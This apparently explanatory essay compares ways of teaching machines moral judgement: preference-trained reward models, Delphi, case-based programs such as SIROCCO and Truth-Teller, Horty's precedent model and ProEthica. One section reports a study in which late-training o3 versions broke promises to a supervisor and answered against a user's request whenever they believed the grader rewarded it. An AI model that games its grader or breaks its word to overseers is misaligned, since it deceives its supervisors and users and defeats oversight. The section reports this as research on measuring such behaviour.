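A standard reward model ranked 98% of pairs correctly before the swap but only 54% afterwards, barely better than guessing. A model that also received the reason "the cube is larger" ranked 82% correctly, and still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason.

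Part of that 28-point improvement came from a second task on which the model with reasons had also trained. A model trained on both tasks without reasons scored 60%, so the reasons themselves added 22 percentage points. How a model uses the reasons also matters. The successful method separated the features connected with the stated reason from all the others and trained the model to explain each choice by the connected features. A simpler method that received the same reasons scored only 62%.

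This is good evidence that reasons can prevent a reward model from learning the wrong lesson, but the setting was easy. Software generated the choices and the reasons, so the reasons were always accurate. A person who explains a moral choice may leave out what mattered most, or think of a respectable reason afterwards.

Language models can also give the same answers as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgments and rationales from people and language models on 500 moral questions. The models often gave the same answer as the majority of people, but even then their rationales differed from people's in how much weight they gave to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what someone deserves.

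### What happens to the other thirty raters?

Truth-Teller produces arguments for both sides, while a reward model gives each answer a single score. How much that score reflects the view of the 30 raters who wanted Victor to keep quiet depends on how the developers combine the raters' choices.

If the developers take a majority vote first, they discard the 30 choices against disclosure, and the reward model learns only that disclosure won. A larger reward gap then always fits that result better, so only the model's other comparisons and the limits of its training restrain the gap. If the developers keep all 100 choices, the gap of 0.85 reflects the size of the minority but not its argument. The same gap could also come from 70 people who are certain and 30 who are equally certain of the opposite, or from 100 people who all lean slightly towards disclosure.

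Averaging expert ratings causes a similar problem. In interviews, the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study revealed different clinical philosophies: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasised culture. Suppose one psychiatrist gives an answer 5 out of 5 because it keeps a distressed person talking, and another gives it 2 because it doesn't mention emergency help. The average of 3.5 suggests the answer is fairly good, which neither of them believes. Adding raters would make the average more precise without making it represent anyone's view.

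Whether this matters depends on why the developers asked people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators:

- **Extension:** annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output themselves.
- **Evidence:** annotators help to establish a fact, which may be whether an output is harmful or whether the community thinks it is.
- **Authority:** annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

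If the annotators are meant to judge as the designers would, the 30 dissenters could be mistaken about what the designers want. If the developers are trying to find out what the community thinks, the split is what they wanted to learn. If the annotators have authority to decide, the 30 were outvoted, which may be fair but doesn't show that they were wrong. A developer who hasn't decided which role the annotators have can't say what the 0.85 measures.

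Expert cases don't always preserve disagreement either. The opinion in Case 90-5 has a single conclusion signed by all seven members of the board. If a member had doubts but kept them out of the text, SIROCCO can't recover them.

### Arguing with a result

Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that later decision-makers can use a judge's reasons. The same is true of the reasons in the board's opinions. An engineer who thinks Case 90-5 doesn't fit her situation can point to the facts the board relied on and show that hers are different.

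A score is much harder to argue with. Victor's client could say that 0.85 is too low, but the raters' choices contain no argument to rebut. The client could ask the developers to collect more choices and retrain the model, which might correct the score but would also change the scores of many answers that have nothing to do with lawyers.

Models trained on people's judgments may still depend on similar past cases, much as SIROCCO does. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on moral judgments and argue that they do well mainly on situations that resemble their training examples. Moral similarity can be hard for such a model to find when the descriptions share few words. For example, the dataset classes both throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother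 as subverting authority, though the two descriptions have almost no words in common.

Liu's group also developed a way to identify the training examples that support a particular prediction. If this method worked for reward models, users could see the cases that supported a score and object that those cases were poor matches for the one being scored. Users still wouldn't see why the raters had judged those cases as they did.

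### Delphi, a moral judge trained on a crowd

Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the best-known attempt to learn morality from a crowd. A user types in a situation in ordinary language, and Delphi returns a short judgment. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), for example, Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

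Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments compiled from existing datasets, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. About 478,000 of these come from rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", so Delphi learned from general norms as well as particular situations. The underlying language model had 11 billion parameters and had already been trained on common-sense questions, which helps when a judgment depends on everyday knowledge, such as that bears are dangerous.

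Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on examples outside its training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, matched them 60.2% of the time. The journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a figure of 79.5% for GPT-4.

These figures measure how well a model predicts a particular group's answers. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the researchers included examples in its prompt, so much of its initial deficit probably arose because the original prompt didn't show what kind of answer they wanted. The comparison is also out of date, because language models have improved a lot since GPT-4.

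After Delphi went online in October 2021, people began posting its answers on social media almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). The demonstration received more than four million queries. Some exposed mistakes that people rarely make, especially queries that combined something terrible with something good, such as committing genocide to create jobs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. Some of these errors may be about facts rather than values, because poor people are often denied their rights in practice. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the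 error rate fell to 0.2%.

Delphi also made mistakes about cultural norms. It correctly labelled a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

The researchers tried two remedies. They asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public, many about race, gender and other identities, and trained a new version with the corrections. That version rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%. They also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's judgments against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert and resolves contradictions. It did 3.7% better on deliberately difficult questions and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. People could also see which judgments and rules led to an answer.

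Unlike a reward model, which learns scores from choices between outputs, Delphi learned to label one situation at a time. But both generalise from a crowd's judgments to almost any text, and neither shows users the cases behind a result. Delphi can also do a reward model's job. Its researchers used it to choose among possible next sentences in stories, and human readers rated the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than those from the strongest alternatives for qualities such as care and fairness. Another team used Delphi to steer programs away from harmful actions in text-based games.

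### What a score is good for

Delphi could answer millions of people because they only had to type a sentence, whereas Truth-Teller and SIROCCO can use only cases that someone has encoded by hand. Training a reward model on preferences also requires human work, but people need much less time and training to choose between two answers than to encode a case.

People can also recognise qualities that they would struggle to define. Two answers might both advise Victor to disclose his inexperience, but only one might help him do it without alarming the client. Truth-Teller would represent both as "tell the truth". A rater would notice the difference, and a reward model could learn from the rater's choice. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* criticises preference data but credits it with rewarding subtle improvements like this, and with being cheap and easy to collect in quantity.

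Most importantly, developers can use a score to train a language model. Reinforcement learning makes better outputs more likely, and to do that it needs a score for each of an enormous number of outputs. A text with one argument for Victor and another for Terry would be more informative to a person, but it doesn't provide that score.

### Learning to side with the grader

A reward model is one kind of grader, meaning an automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that learns to produce high-scoring answers may come to aim at whatever the grader rewards, even where that differs from what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is aiming at.

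In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reported a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders who reward completing a task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty; for the other, they described the reverse.

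The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that required a restricted tool. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. They counted how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
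| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept or broke its word largely according to what it believed the grader would reward, and it sided with the grader against the company's leadership. In an example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version for an odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

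These versions of o3 came from a training run focused on capabilities and received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the version the public used. The graders in the invented documents also weren't reward models trained on people's preferences. The danger comes from training against a score, whatever the score is based on. If developers rewarded a language model for agreeing with NSPE's board, it could learn to write whatever the grader scored highly. Nobody trains a model to score well on SIROCCO, so it avoids this problem but also can't improve a model.

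### Does preferring something make it right?

An old objection to training a reward model on preferences is that people can prefer the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is false. Raters who have never hired a lawyer might likewise prefer a soothing answer telling Victor that he has nothing to disclose. The reward model would then learn to score that answer higher.

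*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model like Delphi at best reproduces the answers one would get by polling the people who supplied its data, which isn't a general sense of ethics. Jiang and colleagues largely accept this. They say Delphi predicts moral judgments rather than prescribing them, and they don't endorse every judgment in its training data. They take their method from an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgments, and they note that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct those patterns.

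A defender of preference training could reply that preferences are still evidence of what is right. Suppose there is a right answer, and each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of choosing it. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Under the same assumption, the majority of a seven-member board whose members are each right 80% of the time will be right about 97% of the time. A large group of less accurate judges can therefore be as reliable as a small group of more accurate ones.

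By the same calculation, if each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because people with similar backgrounds tend to make the same ones. A thousand more American crowdworkers might not have corrected Delphi's view of table manners in India.

The same doubts apply to the board. Its members share a profession and may share its blind spots, as the old opinions on bidding suggest, so they can agree on a wrong conclusion just as a crowd can.

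The board's authority is also limited. Coyne suggests that annotators can have authority over a system's behaviour if they are a random or representative sample of the public, which the board is not, and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. Engineers who join the society have perhaps accepted its judgment, but the tenants in Case 90-5 never did.

The board adds an argument that readers can assess for themselves, so someone who has never heard of NSPE can reach the conclusion in Case 90-5 without deferring to the board. A reader who follows SIROCCO's suggestions only because the board cited those cases is relying on agreement, as is someone who relies on a reward model's score. The tests of Delphi and SIROCCO also rely on agreement, so their results can't show whether the crowd or the board was right.

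## Do case comparisons rest on hidden principles?

Anyone who wants to follow the board's reasoning in Case 90-5 has to decide which later cases resemble it. The apartment building in that case and Nadia's warehouse both have a structural danger that a client wants kept secret. They also share endless irrelevant properties, such as being more than a mile from the Moon, and have just as many differences. To recognize which properties are irrelevant, a person must already have some idea of what matters. A critic of case-based reasoning will call that idea a principle, whether or not anyone has written it down, and will add that it determines the outcome of the new case, while the old case only illustrates it.

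### The objection in law and bioethics

The maxim that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle. Frederick Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that it is close to a useless tautology without a substantive criterion of likeness. For example, a landlord and his tenants could both appeal to the maxim after an engineer inspects their building. The landlord could compare the building to the house in Case 82-2, because both engineers inspected a home and owed the client confidentiality, while the tenants could compare it to the building site in Case 84-5, because both places were dangerous.

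Which new cases a precedent covers depends on the criterion used to compare them. In a well-known Scottish case, somebody fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that whether the decision also covers a contaminated pie or a badly made ladder depends on whether the bottle of ginger beer is treated as a beverage, a consumable, or any article that can injure people if made carelessly. The facts fit all three descriptions, and lawyers usually choose between them by reading the court's reasons.

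The problem arises even before a lawyer compares two cases, because the lawyer must first find the right past case. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* makes this point central to a challenge it credits to Larry Alexander, Richard Posner, Ronald Dworkin and others. Alexander's version is the most severe. He thinks that a judge who claims to reason by analogy is either applying a rule or making a fresh judgement about what would be best, and that analogy is not a third method.

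The philosopher Bruce Waller reconstructed such arguments as deductions. For Nadia, the reconstruction would go like this:

1. We agree that Engineer A should have told the tenants about the danger.
2. The most plausible reason for thinking so is a principle, such as "engineers must warn people in serious danger, even if a client wants silence".
3. That principle also covers Nadia.
4. So, to be consistent, we must accept that Nadia should warn the workers.

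Once the second step is written out, the conclusion about Nadia follows from the principle, and Case 90-5 is only evidence for that principle. Shecaira (2013) revises Waller's account but keeps its main insight, that the best analogical arguments rely at least implicitly on a moral or legal principle.

In 1991 the bioethicist John Arras made a similar objection to the revived casuistry, whose supporters say they work upwards from cases. A case doesn't come with its morally relevant facts already marked. Whether a surrogacy contract is more like babysitting or prostitution depends on what a person already thinks about bodies, work and money. Arras also worried that casuists who rely on social consensus to decide which facts are relevant will find it hard to criticise their society.

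### Can the comparison come before the principle?

Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, concedes a good deal of this. He describes legal analogy in five steps, which look like this for the warehouse:

1. The source case, Case 90-5, has certain features: a dangerous structure, people who don't know about it, and a client who demands secrecy.
2. The target case, Nadia's, shares some of these features and may have others of its own.
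3. The board treated the source case in a certain way, by condemning the engineer's silence.
4. Some principle explains why. People may announce, create or discover it while they think about the two cases together.
5. Nadia's case falls under the same principle, so it should be treated in the same way.

Sunstein calls the fourth step the crucial and most difficult one. He differs from the critics mainly about when the reasoner finds the principle. Nadia might begin with a sense that the two cases belong together and try out the principle that engineers must report every defect. She might then remember Case 82-2, where the board condemned an engineer for passing on a report of minor faults, and narrow the principle to serious dangers. She didn't have the final principle when she began, and she needed both cases to find it.

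In earlier work Sunstein argued that people can agree on a result, and even on a modest principle behind it, without agreeing on a theory. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements". A utilitarian and a Kantian might both condemn Engineer A's silence, the utilitarian because tenants could die and the Kantian because it treated them as obstacles to winning a lawsuit. This is a good answer to critics who think casuists need a complete moral theory, but not to Waller or Shecaira, who say only that they need a principle, because Sunstein's fourth step contains one.

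Jonsen and Toulmin go further and place moral certainty in the cases themselves. They compare moral judgement to clinical diagnosis, in which an experienced doctor recognises measles by its likeness to typical cases and may be much surer of the diagnosis than of any general theory of disease. In their view, people learn what is relevant through long experience with cases, and maxims summarise what they have learned. This reply is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't answer Arras's worry about criticism, because the engineers who once wrote opinions against competitive bidding also had long experience with cases.

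*Legal Reason* (2005) also defends analogy as a valid form of reasoning, and traces it to an innate human capacity to recognise the general in the particular. A strong argument on this side is that even if every judgement of likeness needed a principle, people would still have to recognise that the facts fall under it. If that recognition needed another principle, they would never finish, so at some point they have to see without a principle that, for example, a cracked beam is a danger.

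That may defend human casuists, but it does little to defend a 1990s computer program like Truth-Teller, which can't recognize what matters in a story about a lawyer. It can find only the similarities that someone has made it able to find.

Emily Sherwin later wrote with Alexander against the usual picture of legal analogy, but her *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (1999) defends the practice without relying on its rational force. She argues that reasoning from precedents gives judges a large body of data, draws on the work of many judges over time, tends to correct biases that lead judges to discount earlier decisions, and keeps legal change gradual. Most of these advantages would carry over to an engineer reading the board's opinions, even if every comparison in them relied on an unstated principle. Keeping change gradual also has a drawback, since it slows the correction of mistakes.

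### Where the designers decided what matters

In these two programs, at least, the choices about relevance are easy to find. Truth-Teller's are mostly in its hierarchy of reasons. In its comparison, Victor and Terry share a reason to speak because "disclose professional inexperience" and "uphold the rules of the game" both sit under fairness. If McLaren and Ashley had instead put the rules of a game under a heading such as "keeping agreements", the program would find no shared reason for telling the truth, only one for silence, even though the stories were the same. It would then move the pair to a different comparison context and write a different text.

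The rules for strengthening reasons contain more of these choices. Under these rules, high trust, altruism and the support of a principle each make a reason stronger, and a moral philosopher could dispute all three. For example, some people would say that a promise to a stranger binds as firmly as a promise to a friend. Truth-Teller can't represent that view, because its designers built the opposing one into the rules.

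The moral judgements built into SIROCCO are harder to see because its case language looks like a neutral record of events. The language has a term for "client demands confidentiality" but none for the client's nationality. Its designers were surely right to treat nationality as irrelevant, but that is still a moral judgement. The program also takes the order of events into account, so its designers must have thought it matters whether a client asked for secrecy before or after the engineer found the danger.

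The largest choice was whose opinions to store. The board held in Case 90-5 that engineers are responsible for disclosing a danger to the public. The American Bar Association's model rules permit a lawyer to reveal a client's confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death, but do not require it. A version of SIROCCO built on opinions about lawyers could retrieve a case with facts much like Nadia's and suggest a weaker duty to its user.

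In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) tried to have a program learn which facts are relevant, using a method that had previously needed people to define each case's features by hand. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, and used its questions as the features. In their small worked example, the questions are whether a defendant is 21 or younger and whether the defendant has three or fewer earlier offences. The case-based program then compares defendants by the answers.

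On 6,172 records of American defendants, it predicted who would reoffend within two years with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for decision trees alone. On simulated applications for a welfare benefit, both methods scored above 99%. So learned relevance can work about as well as an ordinary learning method, at least for predicting outcomes.

A program that learns from decided cases that being under 22 matters still relies on a hidden principle, because it has made a generalisation and moved some way towards principle induction. People also chose what to record about each defendant. Paulino-Passos and Toni ran some of their tests without race and gender, which barely changed the accuracy, but accuracy does not measure whether those facts *ought* to count.

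### Three claims about principles

"Reasoning without principles" can mean that a program contains no principles, that it induces none from its cases, or that it does not rank the ones it has. The relevance objection affects each of these claims differently.

| Claim | Truth-Teller | SIROCCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no principles | False: people linked principles to many of its reasons | False: it stores the provisions of the code |
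| Induces no principles from its cases | True | True |
| Does not rank principles | Mostly true: no principle outranks another, but some attributes make a reason stronger | True of the program, but the opinions it stores contain rankings |

McLaren and Ashley never made the claim in the top row, which is the one the objection refutes. Their model was Strong's procedure, whose first step is to identify principles.

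The claim that the programs work without induced principles holds with one qualification, which is that the designers may have done some induction themselves by generalising from cases. McLaren and Ashley developed Truth-Teller's representation by testing it repeatedly on dilemmas, and they presumably noticed which distinctions kept mattering.

Truth-Teller's strength rule ranks a more critical reason above a less critical one, so the program has a built-in standard for what makes a reason weighty. But it has no fixed order in which, say, fairness comes before avoiding harm. SIROCCO's ranking comes from the board, which let public safety override confidentiality in Case 90-5 and tied that ranking to the presence of a danger.

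A standard of relevance doesn't have to include a ranking. To compare Nadia's case with Case 90-5, a person needs to know that danger counts in favour of disclosure and that a client's demand for secrecy counts against it, but doesn't need to know in advance which matters more. The relevance objection shows only that a person must know which facts count for or against disclosure before comparing the cases, so past decisions might still supply the ranking.

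### A precedent as a ranking of reasons

Legal philosophers have explained how precedents could guide later cases without creating rules. Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. John Horty formalized this idea using tools from the research on law and AI that followed HYPO. These tools included "factors", which Rissland and colleagues say are closely related to HYPO's dimensions.

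A factor, in this model, is a fact that favours one side. A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is a set of one or more factors favouring the winner. Call that reason *U*, and call the set of all the factors on the losing side *L*. The decision ranks *U* above *L*. More generally, for any set *A* of factors favouring the winner and any set *B* favouring the loser:

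*A* outranks *B* if *A* contains all of *U* and *L* contains all of *B*.

Adding support can't weaken the winning side, and removing opposition can't strengthen the losing side. A later decision-maker may reach any decision that fits the rankings so far. The precedents rule out any decision that would rank one set both above and below another.

Here is a simplified version of Case 90-5, along with two later cases. Petra, another invented engineer, also has a client who wants her to keep quiet about a dangerous building, but a city inspector already knows about the danger and is arranging repairs.

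| Case | Factors for disclosure | Factors for silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 90-5 (simplified) | Immediate danger; people at risk don't know | Client demands secrecy; findings are part of a lawsuit | Disclose, because of the danger |
| Nadia | Immediate danger; people at risk don't know | Client demands secrecy | Bound: disclose |
| Petra | Immediate danger; people at risk don't know | Client demands secrecy; inspector already knows | Open |

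Suppose a later board wanted to approve of Nadia's silence. Its only possible reason would be the client's demand. It would have to rank that demand above all the factors favoring disclosure combined, and therefore above the danger alone. But in Case 90-5, the danger outranked the client's demand. To be consistent with that ranking, the board has to find that Nadia should have disclosed the danger.

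In Petra's case, the board could approve of silence on the grounds that the inspector knows about the danger. That would rank the inspector's knowledge above the danger, and it wouldn't conflict with Case 90-5, which involved no inspector. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. But the board could not rely on the client's demand alone, because that would contradict Case 90-5, as it would have in Nadia's case. The board could also decide that Petra should warn the residents anyway, because inspectors can be slow. The model allows either decision and doesn't determine which is better.

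The board's reason also affects which later cases its decision binds. Suppose the warehouse workers have already noticed the sagging roof. On a strict comparison of all the factors, Nadia's case is now weaker than Case 90-5, because one factor in favour of disclosure has gone, so a simpler theory of precedent would leave her case open. In Horty's model she is still bound, because the simplified board relied on the danger alone. If it had relied on both the danger and the tenants' ignorance, she would not be bound. A database of only facts and outcomes would record these two versions of the board's decision identically, which is a good argument for recording the board's explanations, as SIROCCO does.

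### Rules that later decisions can refine

Many lawyers would say that Case 90-5 introduced the rule "disclose an immediate danger", which later decision-makers may modify as new cases come up. But if a judge can rewrite a rule whenever it is inconvenient, the rule doesn't seem to bind anyone.

The usual answer, which Horty credits to the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson, is that a later decision may change the rule only by narrowing it. The narrowed rule must still give the same result in the case that introduced the original rule and in every other case that relied on it. For Petra, the board could add "unless an inspector already knows". For Nadia, it might try "unless the client demands secrecy", but the client in Case 90-5 also demanded secrecy, so the narrowed rule would no longer support the original decision.

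*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that the two accounts are equivalent, because ranking reasons and refining rules under these conditions leave a later court with the same freedom. Horty prefers to think of courts as gradually building a shared priority ordering on reasons, but the same process can be described in terms of rules.

This weakens the contrast between cases and rules. If a collection of cases records the reasons for each decision, and later decisions have to respect those reasons, the collection is also a set of rules with exceptions. Choosing precedents over a rulebook is then partly a choice about how to write the rules down.

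Precedents still differ from the rules that MedEthEx learned in that they settle fewer cases. MedEthEx's rule also determined answers for the two cases that its training cases left open, whereas with precedents somebody would still have had to decide them.

Horty's proof doesn't answer the relevance objection either. Suppose a board determined to excuse Nadia narrowed the rule to "disclose an immediate danger if your findings are part of a lawsuit". This rule meets the two conditions, since it is narrower than the original and still condemns Engineer A, but it lets Nadia off because there is no lawsuit about her warehouse. The factor model blocks it because the lawsuit counts in favour of silence and so can't also be a condition for disclosure. Past decisions can supply the ranking, but people still have to supply the factors and decide which side each one favours before the model can compare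 anything.

Ethics also lacks the authority that makes precedents bind in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-law courts must often follow earlier decisions even if those decisions were wrong, whereas individuals usually feel free to reconsider. Under the model, Nadia can't consistently stay silent and accept Case 90-5. A lower court in that position would have to follow the precedent, but Nadia could argue that the board made a mistake.

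### Building up a machine's norms one decision at a time

Horty and the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto have proposed using this kind of precedent to give artificial agents their norms. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of a talk by Canavotto on the idea, which she was developing with Horty and Eric Pacuit. They call the approach hybrid. Nobody has to write a complete set of norms in advance, because different people can contribute decisions as situations arise. They suggest a robot childminder as a possible application.

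One of Horty's examples, about two parents, Jo and Jack, suggests how it might work. Nine-year-old Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner, and she asks to stay up and watch television. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next day twelve-year-old Max asks Jack. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack says no because the homework isn't finished.

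A robot that stored these decisions would rank being at least nine above an unfinished dinner. It would also rank unfinished homework above the combination of being at least nine and having done the chores. If Emma asked to stay up with her chores done and her homework unfinished, the robot would have to refuse, although neither parent had ruled on Emma's homework. If she made the same request on the last night before the school holidays, the timing would be a new factor in her favour, so the robot could allow it without contradicting either parent, or it could ask them.

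This approach spares Jo and Jack from writing a rulebook and lets the robot explain a refusal by pointing to a parent's decision. But the result depends on the order of events. If Max had gone to Jo first and she had let him stay up because of his age, Jack would have had to allow the same thing the next time. The household's values would partly reflect who happened to be at home. The parents can overrule an old decision, but only if they notice that it has become a problem.

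The Vienna Science and Technology Fund describes a later project, AXAIS, which aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. Horty leads it with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. Their approach combines language processing with logic and legal reasoning, and would derive complex norms from simple decisions.

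Researchers also still disagree about how to model precedents when the factors form a hierarchy. A cracked beam and a blocked fire exit might both establish the more general factor "the residents are in danger", but one might establish it much more strongly than the other. Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, objected that hierarchical models can't account for this difference. In *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply that some of his examples treat the general factor as a matter of degree, and that a version of van Woerkom's model designed for degrees can handle them.

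## What have language models changed about reasoning from expert cases?

Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and Horty's model of precedent all need a person to encode cases as symbols before they can compare them. For SIROCCO, that meant encoding the board's opinions by hand. A language model takes ordinary text as input, so it can draft the encoding itself.

Developers can also use decided cases to steer a language model, so that it answers a new request in line with how people judged similar ones. This is riskier than retrieval. An engineer who gets a bad match from a retrieval program wastes time on an irrelevant opinion, but a model that relies on a bad match may give someone bad advice without mentioning the case behind it.

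### ProEthica's nine components

Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University built ProEthica to encode and retrieve cases. It uses opinions from the same board as SIROCCO and extends McLaren's approach. In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (2025), an early description of the system, Rauch says it should assist human judgment, not replace it.

A language model left to itself might call the same thing a "duty" in one opinion and a "responsibility" in the next. ProEthica therefore gives the model an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines what it may extract. Rauch and Weber use nine kinds of component:

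- **Roles**, such as engineer or client.
- **Principles**, the abstract values that come with a role.
- **Obligations**, the concrete duties that follow from the principles.
- **States**, the circumstances in which the duties apply.
- **Resources**, the available knowledge, including code provisions.
- **Actions**, what the professionals do.
- **Events**, what prompts them to do it.
- **Capabilities**, what they are able to do.
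- **Constraints**, what limits them.

The vocabulary can grow. When the model finds something that fits no existing definition, a person decides whether to add a new class.

### An engineer hands work to AI

Rauch and Weber demonstrate the program on Case 24-2, which appears in full in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has to write a report for Client W on a contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A puts the client's information into AI software, which drafts the report, and uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool for the designs.

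Engineer A checks the report thoroughly but gives the designs only a cursory review. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board found using AI for the designs acceptable in itself, but said Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep proper control of the work before sealing it. It also concluded that Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it.

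The board discussed a precedent, Case 98-3, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM that promised to make designing a highway as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered design services with no experience of such work. The board repeated its warning from that case that technology must not replace engineering judgment. But it distinguished Engineer A from the earlier engineer because Engineer A "is not incompetent".

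### Three passes over one opinion

ProEthica goes through the opinion three times, and each pass builds on the one before. A person reviews the results after each pass:

| Pass | Components extracted | Examples | What the reviewer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 49: 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | "Engineer lacks AI competence" | Edited 2 definitions, approved 1 new class |
| Norms | 74: 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | "Verify AI-generated designs" | Modified 3 definitions, approved 2 new classes |
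| Time | 10: 3 events, 7 actions (plus 18 relations between components) | "Client requests AI design" | Adjusted 1 causal chain |

(The passes add up to 133 components, although Rauch and Weber give a total of 134.)

The program then looks for conflicts among the components. In this case it found two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between timely delivery and validation. It also listed five things Engineer A could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

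Some of the published examples don't match the opinion. In one, Client W requests an AI design, but in the opinion Engineer A chose to use AI without any such request. One causal chain runs from "lacks competence" to "violates obligation", but the board attributed the violation to poor oversight by a competent engineer. Section II.1.a of the code appears as a resource, but it is not among the nine provisions the opinion lists.

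These are short labels in a brief demonstration paper and may stand for fuller, more accurate entries. "Engineer lacks AI competence" is defensible if it only means that Engineer A had never used the drafting tool. But the difference matters for retrieval, because recording Engineer A as incompetent would make the case look more similar to Case 98-3 on the point where the board distinguished them.

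Because the components are named, anyone who reads the opinion beside the table can find these mismatches in a few minutes. But the person reviewing the passes evidently let them through. Checking 133 plausible labels is tedious, and a reviewer reading a sensible-looking list may be less alert than someone writing each entry from scratch.

Parts of the opinion have no single correct encoding. Its discussion says that AI shaped the documents so much that the code's section on giving credit warrants disclosure, but its conclusion says that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose. A program could extract either statement accurately and still mislead an engineer who later asks about disclosure.

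### How well does it find precedents?

ProEthica compares cases by turning each component into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics*, this method recovered the board's citations at 3 to 8 times the random rate and did better than embedding whole sections of the opinions.

How useful it is to do 3 to 8 times better than random depends on the random rate. The test covered 119 cases. Suppose the board cited three of the other 118. Ten random suggestions would find about 8% of the cited cases on average, so a program that did 3 to 8 times better would find between 25% and 68%. A single random suggestion would be right 2.5% of the time, so the program's would be right 8% to 20% of the time. An engineer would happily use a program that found two-thirds of the relevant precedents in ten suggestions,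 but would soon give up on one whose top suggestion was wrong nine times out of ten.

The test also used 119 of the 650 cases in the board's archive. Ten random suggestions from the full archive would find only about 1.5% of the cited cases, so ProEthica would have to beat chance by a much larger factor to be as useful there as in the test.

For two reasons, a test like this could overstate the performance of a program that uses a language model. First, a decided case includes the board's analysis as well as the facts. If the program extracts its components from both, the board's reasoning helps it find the board's citations, but an engineer with a new problem has no such analysis to give it. Second, the language model may have seen the opinions, including their citations, during training. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the same concern about public ethics benchmarks in *Beyond Verdicts*.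 New opinions would make a fairer test. NSPE (2025) announced Cases 24-1 to 24-5 in September 2025, so a model whose training data ended earlier could not have memorised them.

In his 2026 dissertation, Rauch also asked evaluators with engineering training about the five linked views of a case that ProEthica produces. They judged all five helpful for analysing cases. This is encouraging, because people are unlikely to use a tool they don't find helpful. But they can find a clear, well-organised analysis helpful even if it wrongly says that the client asked for AI.

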